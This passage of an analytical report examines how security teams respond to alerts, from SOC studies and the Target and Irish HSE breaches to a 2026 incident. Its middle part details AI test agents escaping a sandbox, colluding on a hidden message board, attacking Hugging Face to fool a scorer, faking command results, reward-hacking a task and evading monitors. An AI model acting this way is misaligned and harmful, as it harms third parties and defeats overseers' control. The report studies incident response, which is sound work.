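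Part of that time went on matching records that did not fit together. To limit the number of alerts, the monitor combined many probes from one address into a single alert, which did not list the machines probed. Yang and colleagues could identify them only from a much larger set of connection records, which the centre deletes after two years. Grouping alerts shortens the queue, as the queueing model predicts, but here it also made the later investigation harder.

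### Which alerts get an investigation

The second set of records comes from a firm that monitors hundreds of other organisations' networks. Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán (2022), in *Ruling the Rules*, traced 62.3 million alerts from 2009 to 2018. The firm's analysts judged that 1.2% of these needed a closer look and grouped them into 150,437 incidents. They rated 13,589 of the incidents as a risk to the customer. In 106 of those, an intruder succeeded before the firm could stop the attack.

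An action rate of 1.2% may mean that the analysts sorted well. About 0.5% of the rules, 672 in total, caused 80% of the alerts, and only 89 of those 672 contributed to an investigation. Some of the others did not fire for months until one event triggered them thousands of times in a day. The rules the firm wrote itself did much better than the ones it bought. They made up 3% of all rules but contributed to 27% of the incidents that were not false alarms.

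The records can't show how many real attacks were among the other 98.8% of alerts, because nobody investigated them. If analysts always dismissed the alerts from a certain rule, the rule would look useless in these figures even if some of its alerts were real. When a rule causes a flood of false alarms, the SOC may also suppress its alerts by hand. If many copies of a rogue agent all set off the same rule within an hour, staff might mistake the flood for a fault in the rule and suppress the only alerts that were detecting the agent.

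For *Alert Alchemy*, Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 people at nine organisations who write or manage detection rules. All 17 judged a rule partly by how many alerts it raised, and 16 mentioned false positives. Only three mentioned attacks a rule might miss. Most considered a flood of alerts the worst possible failure in their SOC.

The SOCs had good reason to fear floods of alerts. At one organisation, a supplier sent out a new rule that treated an outdated but still common kind of network traffic as malicious. One analyst recalled that the resulting alerts "broke everything". A large enough flood can crash the database, and then the SOC sees nothing. But the priorities also reflect which mistakes staff hear about. Colleagues complain about a noisy rule the same day, while a missed attack may never be discovered. Vermeer and colleagues found hardly any procedures for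 learning from missed attacks, so the supercomputing centre's new rule about mining looks like an exception.

Most research on the problem looks for ways to sort alerts after they arrive. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and Ozawa, 2026) reviews 87 core studies of AI systems that filter, rank, connect or explain alerts. *Alert Alchemy* calls such systems "end of pipe" solutions and argues for better rules instead. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) also cites research attributing analysts' workload more to vague rules than to missing ones. None of the 17 interviewees named AI as an important way to replace rules, but the interviews ended in March 2022, before the AI assistants tested in newer experiments were available.

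### What analysts mean by a false positive

The figure in the title *99% False Positives* comes from one lead analyst, who told interviewers he estimated that 99% of his SOC's alarms were false positives and that the team still had to look at them. Alahmadi and colleagues found that most such alarms were what they call benign triggers, where the activity matched the rule but the organisation had a legitimate reason for it. At one retailer, an alarm for database attacks went off each time the shop sold a certain kind of table, because the product's name was also a database command.

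Benign triggers are the largest category in the supercomputing centre's table, and include 2.7 million alerts caused by outside firms the centre had hired to test its security. The most persistent "attacker" in its records, active on 573 days, was a testing tool that a SOC member had set up and not documented. A single figure for false positives, such as the 90% given in *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025), doesn't show how many of the alerts were benign triggers.

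Better detection software can reduce real errors, but it can't remove benign triggers, because in those cases the software has worked as intended. To dismiss benign triggers quickly, an analyst needs to know the organisation. One team investigated a burst of strange traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had told them about. Another investigated a large flow of data from a customer to a different company, then learned that the customer had just bought that company.

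A cloud provider looking for rogue agents would have this problem in an extreme form. Many honest customers now use AI agents that rent servers or make payments by themselves. An alert that an AI agent seems to be operating an account would often be correct, but the agent's activity would nearly always be harmless. The analyst would need to know whether a person had authorised the agent, and the provider's records might not show this.

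Analysts disagree about how much of a problem false positives are. In the survey that preceded Alahmadi's interviews, 14 of 20 practitioners agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 agreed that most detection systems raised an overwhelming number of alerts. But the 18 SOC members interviewed for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) did not see false positives as a major problem. Some of the disagreement may be about definitions, since analysts who don't count benign triggers as false positives will report far fewer of them. All of these samples are small, and Alahmadi and colleagues recruited theirs through their own institutional contacts.

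Analysts seem to be better at judging alarms than at explaining their judgements. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested 12 employees of one SOC on alarms from their own workplace. The employees correctly separated real problems from false alarms in 83% of cases but rarely gave a correct justification. This weakness becomes serious when analysts cannot act on their own judgement and have to persuade a manager or a customer to shut something down.

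Companies that sell security software publish surveys with much larger samples. Vectra AI, which sells threat detection, surveyed 2,000 analysts for a 2023 report arguing that current methods were unsustainable. According to Security Magazine's *90% of SOC analysts believe current threat detection tools are effective* (2023), the report put the cost of sorting alerts by hand at $3.3 billion a year in the United States alone. Yet nine in ten of the analysts surveyed thought their tools worked. Surveys are a poor way to count ignored alerts because people don't keep track of alerts they never opened.

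### How fast attackers move

Whether three and a half hours is a fast response depends on the attacker. The security company CrowdStrike reports "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access to one machine and their move to another. Its 2025 threat report put the average for criminal intrusions in 2024 at 48 minutes and the fastest at 51 seconds. Mandiant, a part of Google that investigates break-ins, reports "dwell time", the number of days an intruder is present before anyone detects them. Its *M-Trends 2025* gave a median of 11 days for 2024.

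Breakout time and dwell time measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that defenders are 11 days too slow. Breakout time ends when the intruder reaches a second machine, which may be long before any serious harm. Dwell time ends at detection, so it leaves out the response. Mandiant's figures come from its own investigations, so a break-in that a company's SOC stopped within an hour would probably never appear in them. CrowdStrike's figure is an average across intrusions that the company observed, and an average can hide a wide spread. Both firms sell protection against the danger they measure, and fast attackers and slow defenders are both good for their business. Their counting methods therefore need checking, though this isn't a reason to dismiss the numbers.

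The analysts at the supercomputing centre were far quicker than Mandiant's typical victim, but they took more than four times as long as CrowdStrike's average intruder took to break out. Breakout time is the more relevant comparison for an agent that copies itself, because closing one account no longer stops the agent once it is running somewhere else. If a rogue agent could spread from a machine as fast as these intruders did in 2024, a SOC would need to finish its whole response within an hour, including at night.

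### Target, 2013

In late 2013, criminals stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target. A staff report for the US Senate's commerce committee, *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), reconstructed the events, relying heavily on press accounts.

| Date in 2013 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November | The attackers enter Target's network |
| 30 November | They finish installing malware on the tills, and detection software raises alerts |
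| 2 December | The software raises more alerts, and card data starts leaving the network |
| 12 December | The US Justice Department warns Target |
| 15 December | Target confirms the breach and removes most of the malware |

Target received the alerts on 30 November, two days before the data theft began, and removed the malware 15 days after the alerts. If the start of the theft counts as the harm, the usable warning time was about minus 13 days.

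Target's staff could work faster than that, and needed only three days after the Justice Department's warning. A three-day response starting on 30 November would have ended on 3 December, one day after the theft began. By the formula this is still too late, but most of the theft would not yet have happened. When harm builds up gradually, a late response can still be worth making. This would apply to an agent that steals money a little at a time, but not to one that needs only one successful copy.

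Alahmadi and colleagues describe how Target handled an alarm from detection software it had bought for $1.6 million a few months earlier. Its SOC in Bangalore noticed the alarm and passed it on to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. In 2014 Target stated that its team had evaluated the activity and decided that it did not need immediate follow-up. If that is accurate, staff triaged and escalated the alert and somebody then misjudged it, although people often describe Target as having ignored its alarms.

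The software could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned this off. Alahmadi and colleagues consider this normal, because false positives have made most SOCs distrust any automatic action that could interrupt business. So false alarms may have contributed to the theft by leading staff to turn off automatic deletion months earlier, even if nobody was too tired to read the alert in November.

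### Ireland's health service, 2021

On 14 May 2021, criminals encrypted a large part of the computer systems of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health system. The HSE switched off its other systems to stop the damage from spreading. Hospitals cancelled appointments and went back to paper, and the full recovery took about four months. PwC's independent review, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), found there had been several warnings.

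| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 March | An employee opens a malicious attachment, and the attackers gain access to one workstation |
| 31 March | Antivirus software on the workstation detects the attackers' tools, but its settings allow it only to monitor |
| 7 May | The attackers reach the HSE's servers |
| 13 May | The antivirus supplier emails the HSE about unhandled threats on at least 16 systems, dating back to 7 May |
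| 14 May | The attackers encrypt the HSE's systems |

The HSE had 44 days to act after the first detection, a week after the first threats on its servers, and less than a day after the supplier's email. Its security team responded to the email by asking the server team to restart the servers. But restarting a server doesn't remove an intruder who controls other machines, and nobody opened an investigation.

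The same attackers got into the Department of Health, a separate body, and several hospitals. According to PwC, the department and one hospital acted on alerts and stopped the attackers from doing the same to them. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre reported that it learned of suspicious activity at the department on 13 May and began to investigate. The next morning, antivirus software and tools installed during the investigation stopped the ransomware there.

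This is about as close to an experiment as real incidents come, because the attackers, the week and the type of ransomware were the same, but some organisations investigated and another did not. The department seems to have had only about a day, so a day could be enough for people who treated the alert as an attack.

The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the response. By May the attackers had been inside the HSE for eight weeks and controlled many powerful accounts, whereas they had reached the other bodies more recently. The HSE was also much larger, with thousands of sites on connected networks, so the same investigation would have taken longer. The department had help from the national centre, and its antivirus software blocked the attack instead of only recording it. An investigation by the HSE on 13 May might have come too late anyway. One on 31 March, when the attackers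 controlled only one workstation, would have had a much better chance of stopping them.

The early alert was therefore the valuable one, but it was also the least alarming, because it concerned a single computer and no patient had been harmed. A rogue agent's first account would probably look just as unimportant.

### Fatigue, missing context or missing authority

Alert fatigue is the most popular explanation for failures like these, but it fits neither the Target nor the HSE case very well. False alarms do make people respond more slowly in laboratory experiments, but Target's team apparently evaluated the alert, and the HSE's team replied to an email about only 16 named systems. At the supercomputing centre, analysts with thousands of alerts a day still found one that mattered. The number of alerts seems to do more of its harm indirectly, when it leads staff to switch off automatic blocking,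 suppress a rule or judge rules by how few alerts they produce.

Missing context explains more, because an analyst who can't tell a harmless match from a dangerous one will usually guess that it is harmless, and will usually be right. This plausibly explains the decision in Minneapolis. It also fits the HSE's decision to restart servers, which makes sense for a technical fault but not for an intruder. Context also explains why the SOC that wrote rules for its own customers got more out of those rules than out of the ones it bought.

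Authority matters most visibly in outsourced SOCs, where an analyst may be certain of a threat and still unable to act. Several of the people Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed said that analysts who could be blamed for a miss, or whose employer could be fined, passed almost everything suspicious on to the customer. This is the over-reporting that Takáts predicts for banks. The customer, who alone can order a shutdown, then receives many weak warnings and has less context than the analyst for judging them.

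At the HSE, unclear responsibility was more of a problem than a lack of authority. PwC found that no single senior person was responsible for cybersecurity. The HSE was able to shut down its entire network within hours of the encryption, but it was nobody's job to take a smaller step in response to a warning. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* similarly argues that old policies and divisions between departments delay responses, particularly in major incidents.

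On this evidence, missing context best explains why the first person to read an alert dismisses it, and missing ownership best explains why a credible warning later stalls. This judgement is tentative because both post-mortems began with a disaster. Other companies may have dismissed similar alerts in the same weeks, for equally poor reasons, but suffered no harm and so had no report written about them.

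## The AI incidents of 2026: who noticed, who acted and how long it took

People broke into Target and the HSE, but in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report, published the following month, gives the times of many events to the minute, including what staff noticed and did. It is the most detailed record so far of whether warnings about rogue agents lead to action in time.

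This should have been an easy case. The agents ran on OpenAI's own computers, so the company could switch them off without anyone's permission, and its staff saw the first signs about 46 days before the break-in.

### How the agents got out

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to have no internet access. The company had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

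The agents could still reach Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. They all used the same login, and during earlier training agents had begun leaving notes for each other there. The notes grew into a message board. Agents also found flaws in Artifactory that let them reach the internet.

Many of the agents on the board had tasks they could not solve honestly. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents looked for ways to cheat and guessed that Hugging Face might hold something useful. Most of them ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, that lacked the safeguards in customers' versions.

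### Three signs before the break-in

OpenAI's staff noticed something wrong at least three times before 11 July, when the agents first got data out of Hugging Face's systems.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did | Days before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response | 46 |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network | Investigated, then let the test continue | 14 |
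| 5 July | An outage, then signs that agents had taken over Artifactory | Took it offline and rebuilt it | 6 |

The first known attempt to reach the internet through Artifactory failed on 8 May, and agents succeeded on 26 May. Around the same time, an internal team saw forbidden internet access and activity on the message board. OpenAI gives no exact date for this observation, so the 46-day figure is approximate.

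On the evening of 26 June, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. They do not seem to have discovered that agents now controlled the service, and on 29 June the agents began running their own commands on it.

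The third sign came from an accidental outage. The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July, and responders trying to restore it found an administrator account that no employee had created. They opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July and had a rebuilt version online about five and a half hours later. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw the agents had used. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

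By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again. So the repair had delayed them for at most about a day after the tests resumed, and nobody was watching for their return during that time.

### Seeing, understanding and deciding

The internal team noticed the internet access around the time it began, and the June alert came within about a day of the takeover. But staff discovered the takeover itself only after nine days, when the agents had broken the service.

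Detection failed after the tests resumed. OpenAI's timeline contains no alert for eleven and a half days, between 8 July, when the agents got back onto the internet, and 19 July. The whole break-in at Hugging Face happened during that gap.

A team saw the message board in May, and responders saw it again in June. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board on 5 and 6 July, or did not see why it mattered that agents were talking to each other. They therefore treated the takeover as a software flaw, fixed it and restarted the same test. The agents soon found another way to do what they had been doing before.

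The decision on 27 June to let the test run looks worst, because staff had an alert and had correctly traced it to that test. They still had reasons to let it continue. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so an agent that scans a network can look as if it is doing its job. The alert would have looked to a SOC analyst like a benign trigger, meaning a correct alert caused by legitimate activity. Staff may also have seen many strange but harmless things in such tests.

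But pausing the run would only have wasted some computing power and annoyed some researchers, whereas an agent moving through the network could do serious damage. A pause was therefore justified even if the staff thought the activity was probably harmless.

It is less clear whether anyone lacked the authority to stop the run. OpenAI describes no such obstacle, but it now plans to clarify who may pause a test or isolate a system when a model misbehaves. It also admits that this kind of behaviour doesn't fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. A similar gap at the HSE meant that staff had a credible warning but no one was responsible for pursuing it.

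If OpenAI had acted as fast on 27 June as it did on 19 July, when responders began stopping the agents five and a half hours after an alert, it would have had more than 13 days to spare. But ending the June run alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in if OpenAI had started a new run the next morning, because the agents that broke in belonged to later runs. The days after 5 July are a fair guide to what would probably have happened. To use the time, OpenAI would have needed to stop the whole series of tests until it understood why agents kept leaving the sandbox.

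### The weekend at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, reconstructs the break-in from the victim's side. It began at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, when a malicious dataset uploaded by an agent made one of Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential settings, including credentials. At 16:07 an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face server. At 22:43 a single stolen credential gave the agents control of several internal groups of servers, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by an IT firm. To prevent this, Hugging Face would have needed to notice the first leak and respond to it within about 18 hours, on a Saturday.

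Hugging Face did not catch the attack in time, although its systems recorded plenty of evidence. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), from 16 July, reports that AI software for sorting security signals discovered the attack through the connection between several signals. noze gives a less favourable account, in which several security tools gave signals during the attack, but nobody connected them in time and the alerts did not get the high priority they deserved.

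Both accounts can be true if the software connected the signals late, or connected them but did not mark the result as urgent. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder "in minutes, any day of the week", which suggests that nobody got an urgent call on the Saturday.

Hugging Face had a harder detection problem than OpenAI. Its investigators recovered about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. Most attempts failed, and Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's explanation that these failures hid the path that worked. Each failed attempt is a chance to notice an agent, which is the main argument for imperfect checks. But thousands of failures in a weekend also hide the few events that most need attention, unless software groups them into one case.

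Hugging Face's security team cut off the agents' network access on Monday 13 July. The agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC that day, about 58 hours after the first leak. The company's disclosure dates the detection to "earlier this week", so it probably also happened on Monday. If so, most of the 58 hours passed before detection, and the response took less than a day.

In the investigation that followed, Hugging Face lost time because it first asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack logs, and they refused. The logs were full of attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and finished the analysis in hours rather than the days it would have expected. Responders can avoid this kind of delay by rehearsing with their tools before an attack.

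### What outside investigators found

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three people found during six days at OpenAI. Two were from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

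OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, all of which were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The attack grew much faster than a human team could have organised it. Within a few hours of the board's first message, more than 50 agents had found it and exchanged over 1,000 messages. On Saturday 11 July, after one agent had got data out of Hugging Face and a second had done the same, hundreds of others stopped their own tasks to help. A responder who saw one agent misbehaving that morning would have been dealing with hundreds by the afternoon. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined.

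The attack also shrank before anyone is known to have acted against it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and by that morning all the main coordinators METR had identified were gone. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face's records show the same drop, from 7,677 actions on 11 July to 3,892 the next day. The agents had also found little to help them fool the scorer. So the defenders may have been lucky. If the coordinators had kept running through Sunday, the agents might have done much more damage in the 58 hours.

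None of the agents seems to have raised the alarm either. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer website, reports that METR looked for attempts to warn a human and found none. In three quotations on the site, agents ask themselves whether they should warn someone. If an agent had reported the board on 8 July, OpenAI would have had more than two days to respond before the first leak. Developers could give agents an easy way to report misconduct by other agents, but people would then have to read those reports too.

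METR's investigation supports the account of what the agents did, but it did not examine how OpenAI responded. OpenAI chose the period the investigators could study, 26 June to 13 July, and its safeguards and its own investigation were out of scope. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the times of its internal alerts and decisions. The date the break-in ended is better supported, because METR's records and Hugging Face's both show 13 July.

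### Five hours and 34 minutes

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but it did not know whose system it was. OpenAI was still running its tests when it contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

The alert that ended them arrived on Sunday 19 July. It was about unusual requests from accounts connected with Artifactory, and at first nobody linked it to Hugging Face.

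| Time (UTC) on 19 July | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents steal access tokens and read 956 stored passwords and keys |
| 15:59 | Agents take control of a machine underneath the sandbox |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:34 | Agents solve the task that the test had set them |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the test |

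The response took 5 hours and 34 minutes, which is slow but not terrible for a security operations centre. The supercomputing centre took about three and a half hours to respond to a much simpler attack. The alert also came at 5 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

Whether the response was fast enough depends on which event counts as the harm. If it is the theft of the passwords and keys, the response was too slow, because responders had 2 hours and 40 minutes and the usable warning time was about minus three hours. If it is another break-in at an outside company, they succeeded, because OpenAI reports none from that day. Some of the stolen keys belonged to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, so an agent with more time might have been able to interfere with the next alert.

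On 13 July, agents stole a key that let them create administrator passes for Artifactory, and they left it where later agents could find it. Nobody at OpenAI noticed the theft for six days. Agents from a different research model then found the key and used it on 19 July, so they did not need to repeat the earlier attack. When a theft like this goes unnoticed, responders have less time to stop the next agent because it can cause harm sooner.

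Stopping the agents took much longer to finish than to start. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by the agents and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, but on 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found another version still running. OpenAI owned every machine involved, and an agent that had rented servers from several providers would have been harder to find.

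OpenAI learned about its part in the break-in almost by chance. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it already had (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face's own investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Each company had part of the explanation, and they combined what they knew nine days after the break-in began.

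### Would the new monitoring have helped?

OpenAI has since expanded a system that uses AI to check agents' reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. OpenAI claims that if this system had been running at the time, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI describes no test and gives no data to support this one-sentence claim.

The dates make a full day's notice plausible. The software would have had to raise an alert by 04:38 UTC on 10 July, and by then the agents had already reached the internet, started a new message board and broken into a computer rented by a customer of another company. The first of these happened more than three days before the break-in. The most obvious sign came too late for that, because an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials at 09:41 on 10 July, only 19 hours before the first leak.

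Many agents also made little effort to hide their reasoning, although they believed that the scorer would check their actions. They wrote openly about what they were doing, so software that read their reasoning could have found plenty of evidence.

False alarms would have been less of a problem in this test than in the search for one rogue session in 100,000. Suppose the test had 30,000 agents, of which 1,200 used the board, and the detector caught 99% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. It would have flagged 1,188 agents that used the board and 288 that didn't, so about 80% of its alerts would have been right. Across all of OpenAI's training and testing, a much smaller share of agents probably do something this serious, so a smaller share of alerts would be right. OpenAI doesn't report how many false alarms the new system raises.

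OpenAI has become better at detecting this particular kind of behaviour since the incident, but its monitors may still miss a different kind of attack. METR used AI software to search the agents' records for tampering and found at least 96 cases in which an agent had faked the result of a command. The software missed others, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors read, while METR found altered results in the records it was given. Both accounts can be true only if the monitors read different logs from the ones METR received, or if OpenAI and METR examined different cases.

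The largest doubt is how people would have responded to the alert. If they had responded as they did on 19 July, they would have started to stop the agents with at least 18 hours to spare. If they had responded as they did on 27 June, they would have linked the alert to a hacking test and let the test continue, so an extra day's notice would have made no difference. OpenAI has also changed its rules so that staff should pause an activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. That change may help more than the earlier alert.

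OpenAI also reports that the filters it uses for customers would have flagged the high-risk parts of the test as unsafe. This is weaker evidence because the test consists of attacking software, so a filter that blocks attacks would have flagged agents that were doing what OpenAI had asked. OpenAI's experiments with a second AI model, which reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out, are more relevant. In preliminary trials, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record that OpenAI tested.

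### How long outsiders waited

People outside a company can respond to a rogue agent only after they hear about it. The events at OpenAI and Hugging Face include four episodes with very different delays.

| Episode | Agents act | Staff notice | Activity stops | Outsiders hear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden internet access | 26 May | About 26 May | 5 July, but resumes by 8 July | 5 August, at a public talk |
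| Takeover of Artifactory | 26 June | 27 June in part, 5 July in full | 5 July | 6 July, when OpenAI tells JFrog about the flaw |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | Probably 13 July at Hugging Face, 20 July at OpenAI | 13 July | 16 July, when Hugging Face announces it |
| Attack on OpenAI's own systems | 19 July | 19 July | From 19 July | 5 August, at the same talk |

OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw within a day of finding it. Software companies have long-established customs for reporting flaws, and a company risks little embarrassment by helping to fix a product. No such custom existed for reporting the message board or the forbidden internet access, and 71 days passed before OpenAI described them publicly.

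An earlier warning might have helped Hugging Face. On 26 May, agents used six credentials that Hugging Face users had carelessly exposed online to set up a small program on its site that relayed the agents' traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the break-in in July. But if Hugging Face had known in May that agents were collecting its users' credentials, it could have searched for other exposed ones and cancelled them. The agents that attacked it in July began with 14 credentials they had found in a public dataset on its site.

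The delay was longer in a separate case in Australia, where an AI agent accessed a Medicare portal on 18 June and the government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. A delay like this includes the time a company takes to discover what its agent did and the time it then takes to tell anyone. Better monitoring would speed up discovery, but a duty to report would shorten only the time between discovery and disclosure.

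At OpenAI, the delays before and after staff noticed an incident both varied widely. The company took nine days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but it told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. In the May events, staff noticed almost at once, and the delay came afterwards. Judged only by how quickly it reported the break-in after discovering it, OpenAI would look excellent, even though Hugging Face had already stopped the attack without its help.

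### Incidents that nobody publishes

The break-in became public because the victim announced it. If the agents had never left OpenAI's network, the takeover of Artifactory would still have been serious, but there might have been no public report on it. Outsiders also know about the decision on 27 June only because OpenAI later had to explain what came next.

The published record therefore leaves out many successes. Suppose a company's staff stop 20 of the year's 21 misbehaving agents before they do any harm. If only the one failure becomes public, outsiders will see a company that missed its only warning. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its on-call staff have stopped a test or rightly let one continue. Without those numbers, it is hard to judge whether the decision on 27 June was careless or an unlucky result of a sensible habit.

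The record also leaves out failures nobody noticed. After the break-in, OpenAI used AI software to review millions of records from past training and tests, and found more cases of agents exceeding their limits. In one, an agent had to set a specific date on a post on a practice social media site, but the site didn't offer that option. The agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the date. It received a reward for completing the task, which made similar behaviour more likely. The incident did no damage outside the company, and OpenAI might not have looked for it without the break-in.

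These two gaps distort the record in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which is larger. So the intervals from July 2026 are better evidence of how a response can fail than of how often responses fail.

Independent investigators could fill part of the gap, but they currently need an invitation from the company. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed without a note. It also admits that it considered how a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its choices. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations of such incidents to become normal. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests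 publishing narrower findings first.

Public pressure can also bring out details. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that 15 state attorneys general had asked OpenAI for more information before its report appeared, and that Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena. But officials can only ask about incidents they have heard of. To learn how often warnings work, they would need companies to report the cases that ended well, with the time of each alert and decision, and the reason for each decision. Such reports would be short because there would be little damage to describe, and they could leave out details that would help an attacker.

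## Systems that pause activity first and investigate afterwards

OpenAI's staff investigated the 27 June alert while the test that triggered it kept running, then decided not to stop the test. Under a default hold, the alert would have stopped the test, and the agents could have continued only after somebody approved a restart.

A default hold changes the formula for usable warning time, W = H + D − L − R. Normally the imposed delay D has nothing to do with the response time R, so a slow enough response uses up any delay. If a check pauses the agent until the responders have finished, D equals R. The two cancel, which leaves

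W = H − L.

The warning is then useful whenever the alert comes before the harm, however slow the responders are. Many holds expire, though. If a hold lasts at most M hours, the formula becomes

W = H − L − max(0, R − M),

so only the part of the response that outlasts the hold counts against the responders.

If each check on the four-step agent paused the next step until a person had reviewed the alert, all four checks could help stop the agent, however slow the response. The probability of stopping it would then be 0.83. Without the pause, reaching that probability requires a response in under 1.5 days. The calculation assumes that the agent can't take the same step at another firm and that the reviewer doesn't approve it without scrutiny.

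### Britain's consent procedure

A British bank can commit a crime by moving money it suspects is the proceeds of crime. To protect itself, it can ask the National Crime Agency for consent and hold the payment while it waits. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, the agency has seven working days to answer, which is nine to eleven calendar days if there are no public holidays. If it refuses in that time, the hold lasts another 31 days while investigators look for grounds to freeze or seize the money. A court can extend the hold by up to a further 186 days.

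If the agency doesn't answer, the law treats its silence as consent, and the bank may make the payment. This rule matters a great deal if many requests go unread. If staff act on one alert in ten, the probability of stopping the four-step agent is still 0.83 when it stays paused until someone reads the alert, but drops to 0.13 when its holds expire and it continues.

CILEx Regulation gives an average of 2.8 days, which suggests that the agency answers most requests in time, though some could still have run past the deadline.

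The Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* reports 57,666 requests in the year to March 2025. They led to 2,048 account freezes, forfeitures and restraints, about one for every 28 requests. These denied £382.6 million to suspected criminals, 59% more than the year before and the highest total for any year. The total varies a lot from year to year. It was £272.6 million in 2022–23, according to the UK government's *Economic Crime Plan 2 outcomes progress report*, before falling to £240.1 million in 2023–24.

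The agency rarely refuses these requests. Financial Institutions News' *NCA publishes SARs report 2020-22* (2023) reports about 83,000 requests in the most recent year it covers and just over 2,000 refusals, many of which the agency later reversed. Refusals increased in 2024–25, according to *UKFIU Annual Report shows Denied DAML Requests up 59%*, a note by the compliance consultancy Neopay. But if the earlier proportion is still roughly right, around 39 in 40 customers wait and then get their payment. Some of them may be criminals whom investigators could not build a case against in time.

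At 2.8 days each, the requests in 2024–25 add up to about 440 years of waiting. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, criticised the burden of the procedure in 2019. Its concerns included the time banks and investigators spent on poor-quality reports, and the harm to customers who suddenly could not use their accounts and whose banks could not tell them why. It still recommended keeping the procedure, but allowing banks to hold only the suspicious sum and leave the customer the rest.

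A British bank might never ask for consent to process a rogue agent's payments. Banks ask when they suspect that money is the proceeds of crime, and an agent might have earned its money by doing honest work online. Since 2023, banks have also been able to make many payments below £1,000 without asking, and that could be enough to rent a few servers.

### The FBI's rapid recall of stolen money

American victims of fraud can get a payment frozen after it has left their bank, through a process the FBI calls the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. The victim asks the bank to recall the money and files a complaint with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. According to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, a team at the center sends the details to a named contact at the receiving bank and asks it to freeze the account. For transfers abroad, the FBI's *International Kill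 Chain Process* adds FinCEN's rapid response team and the FBI office responsible for the receiving country.

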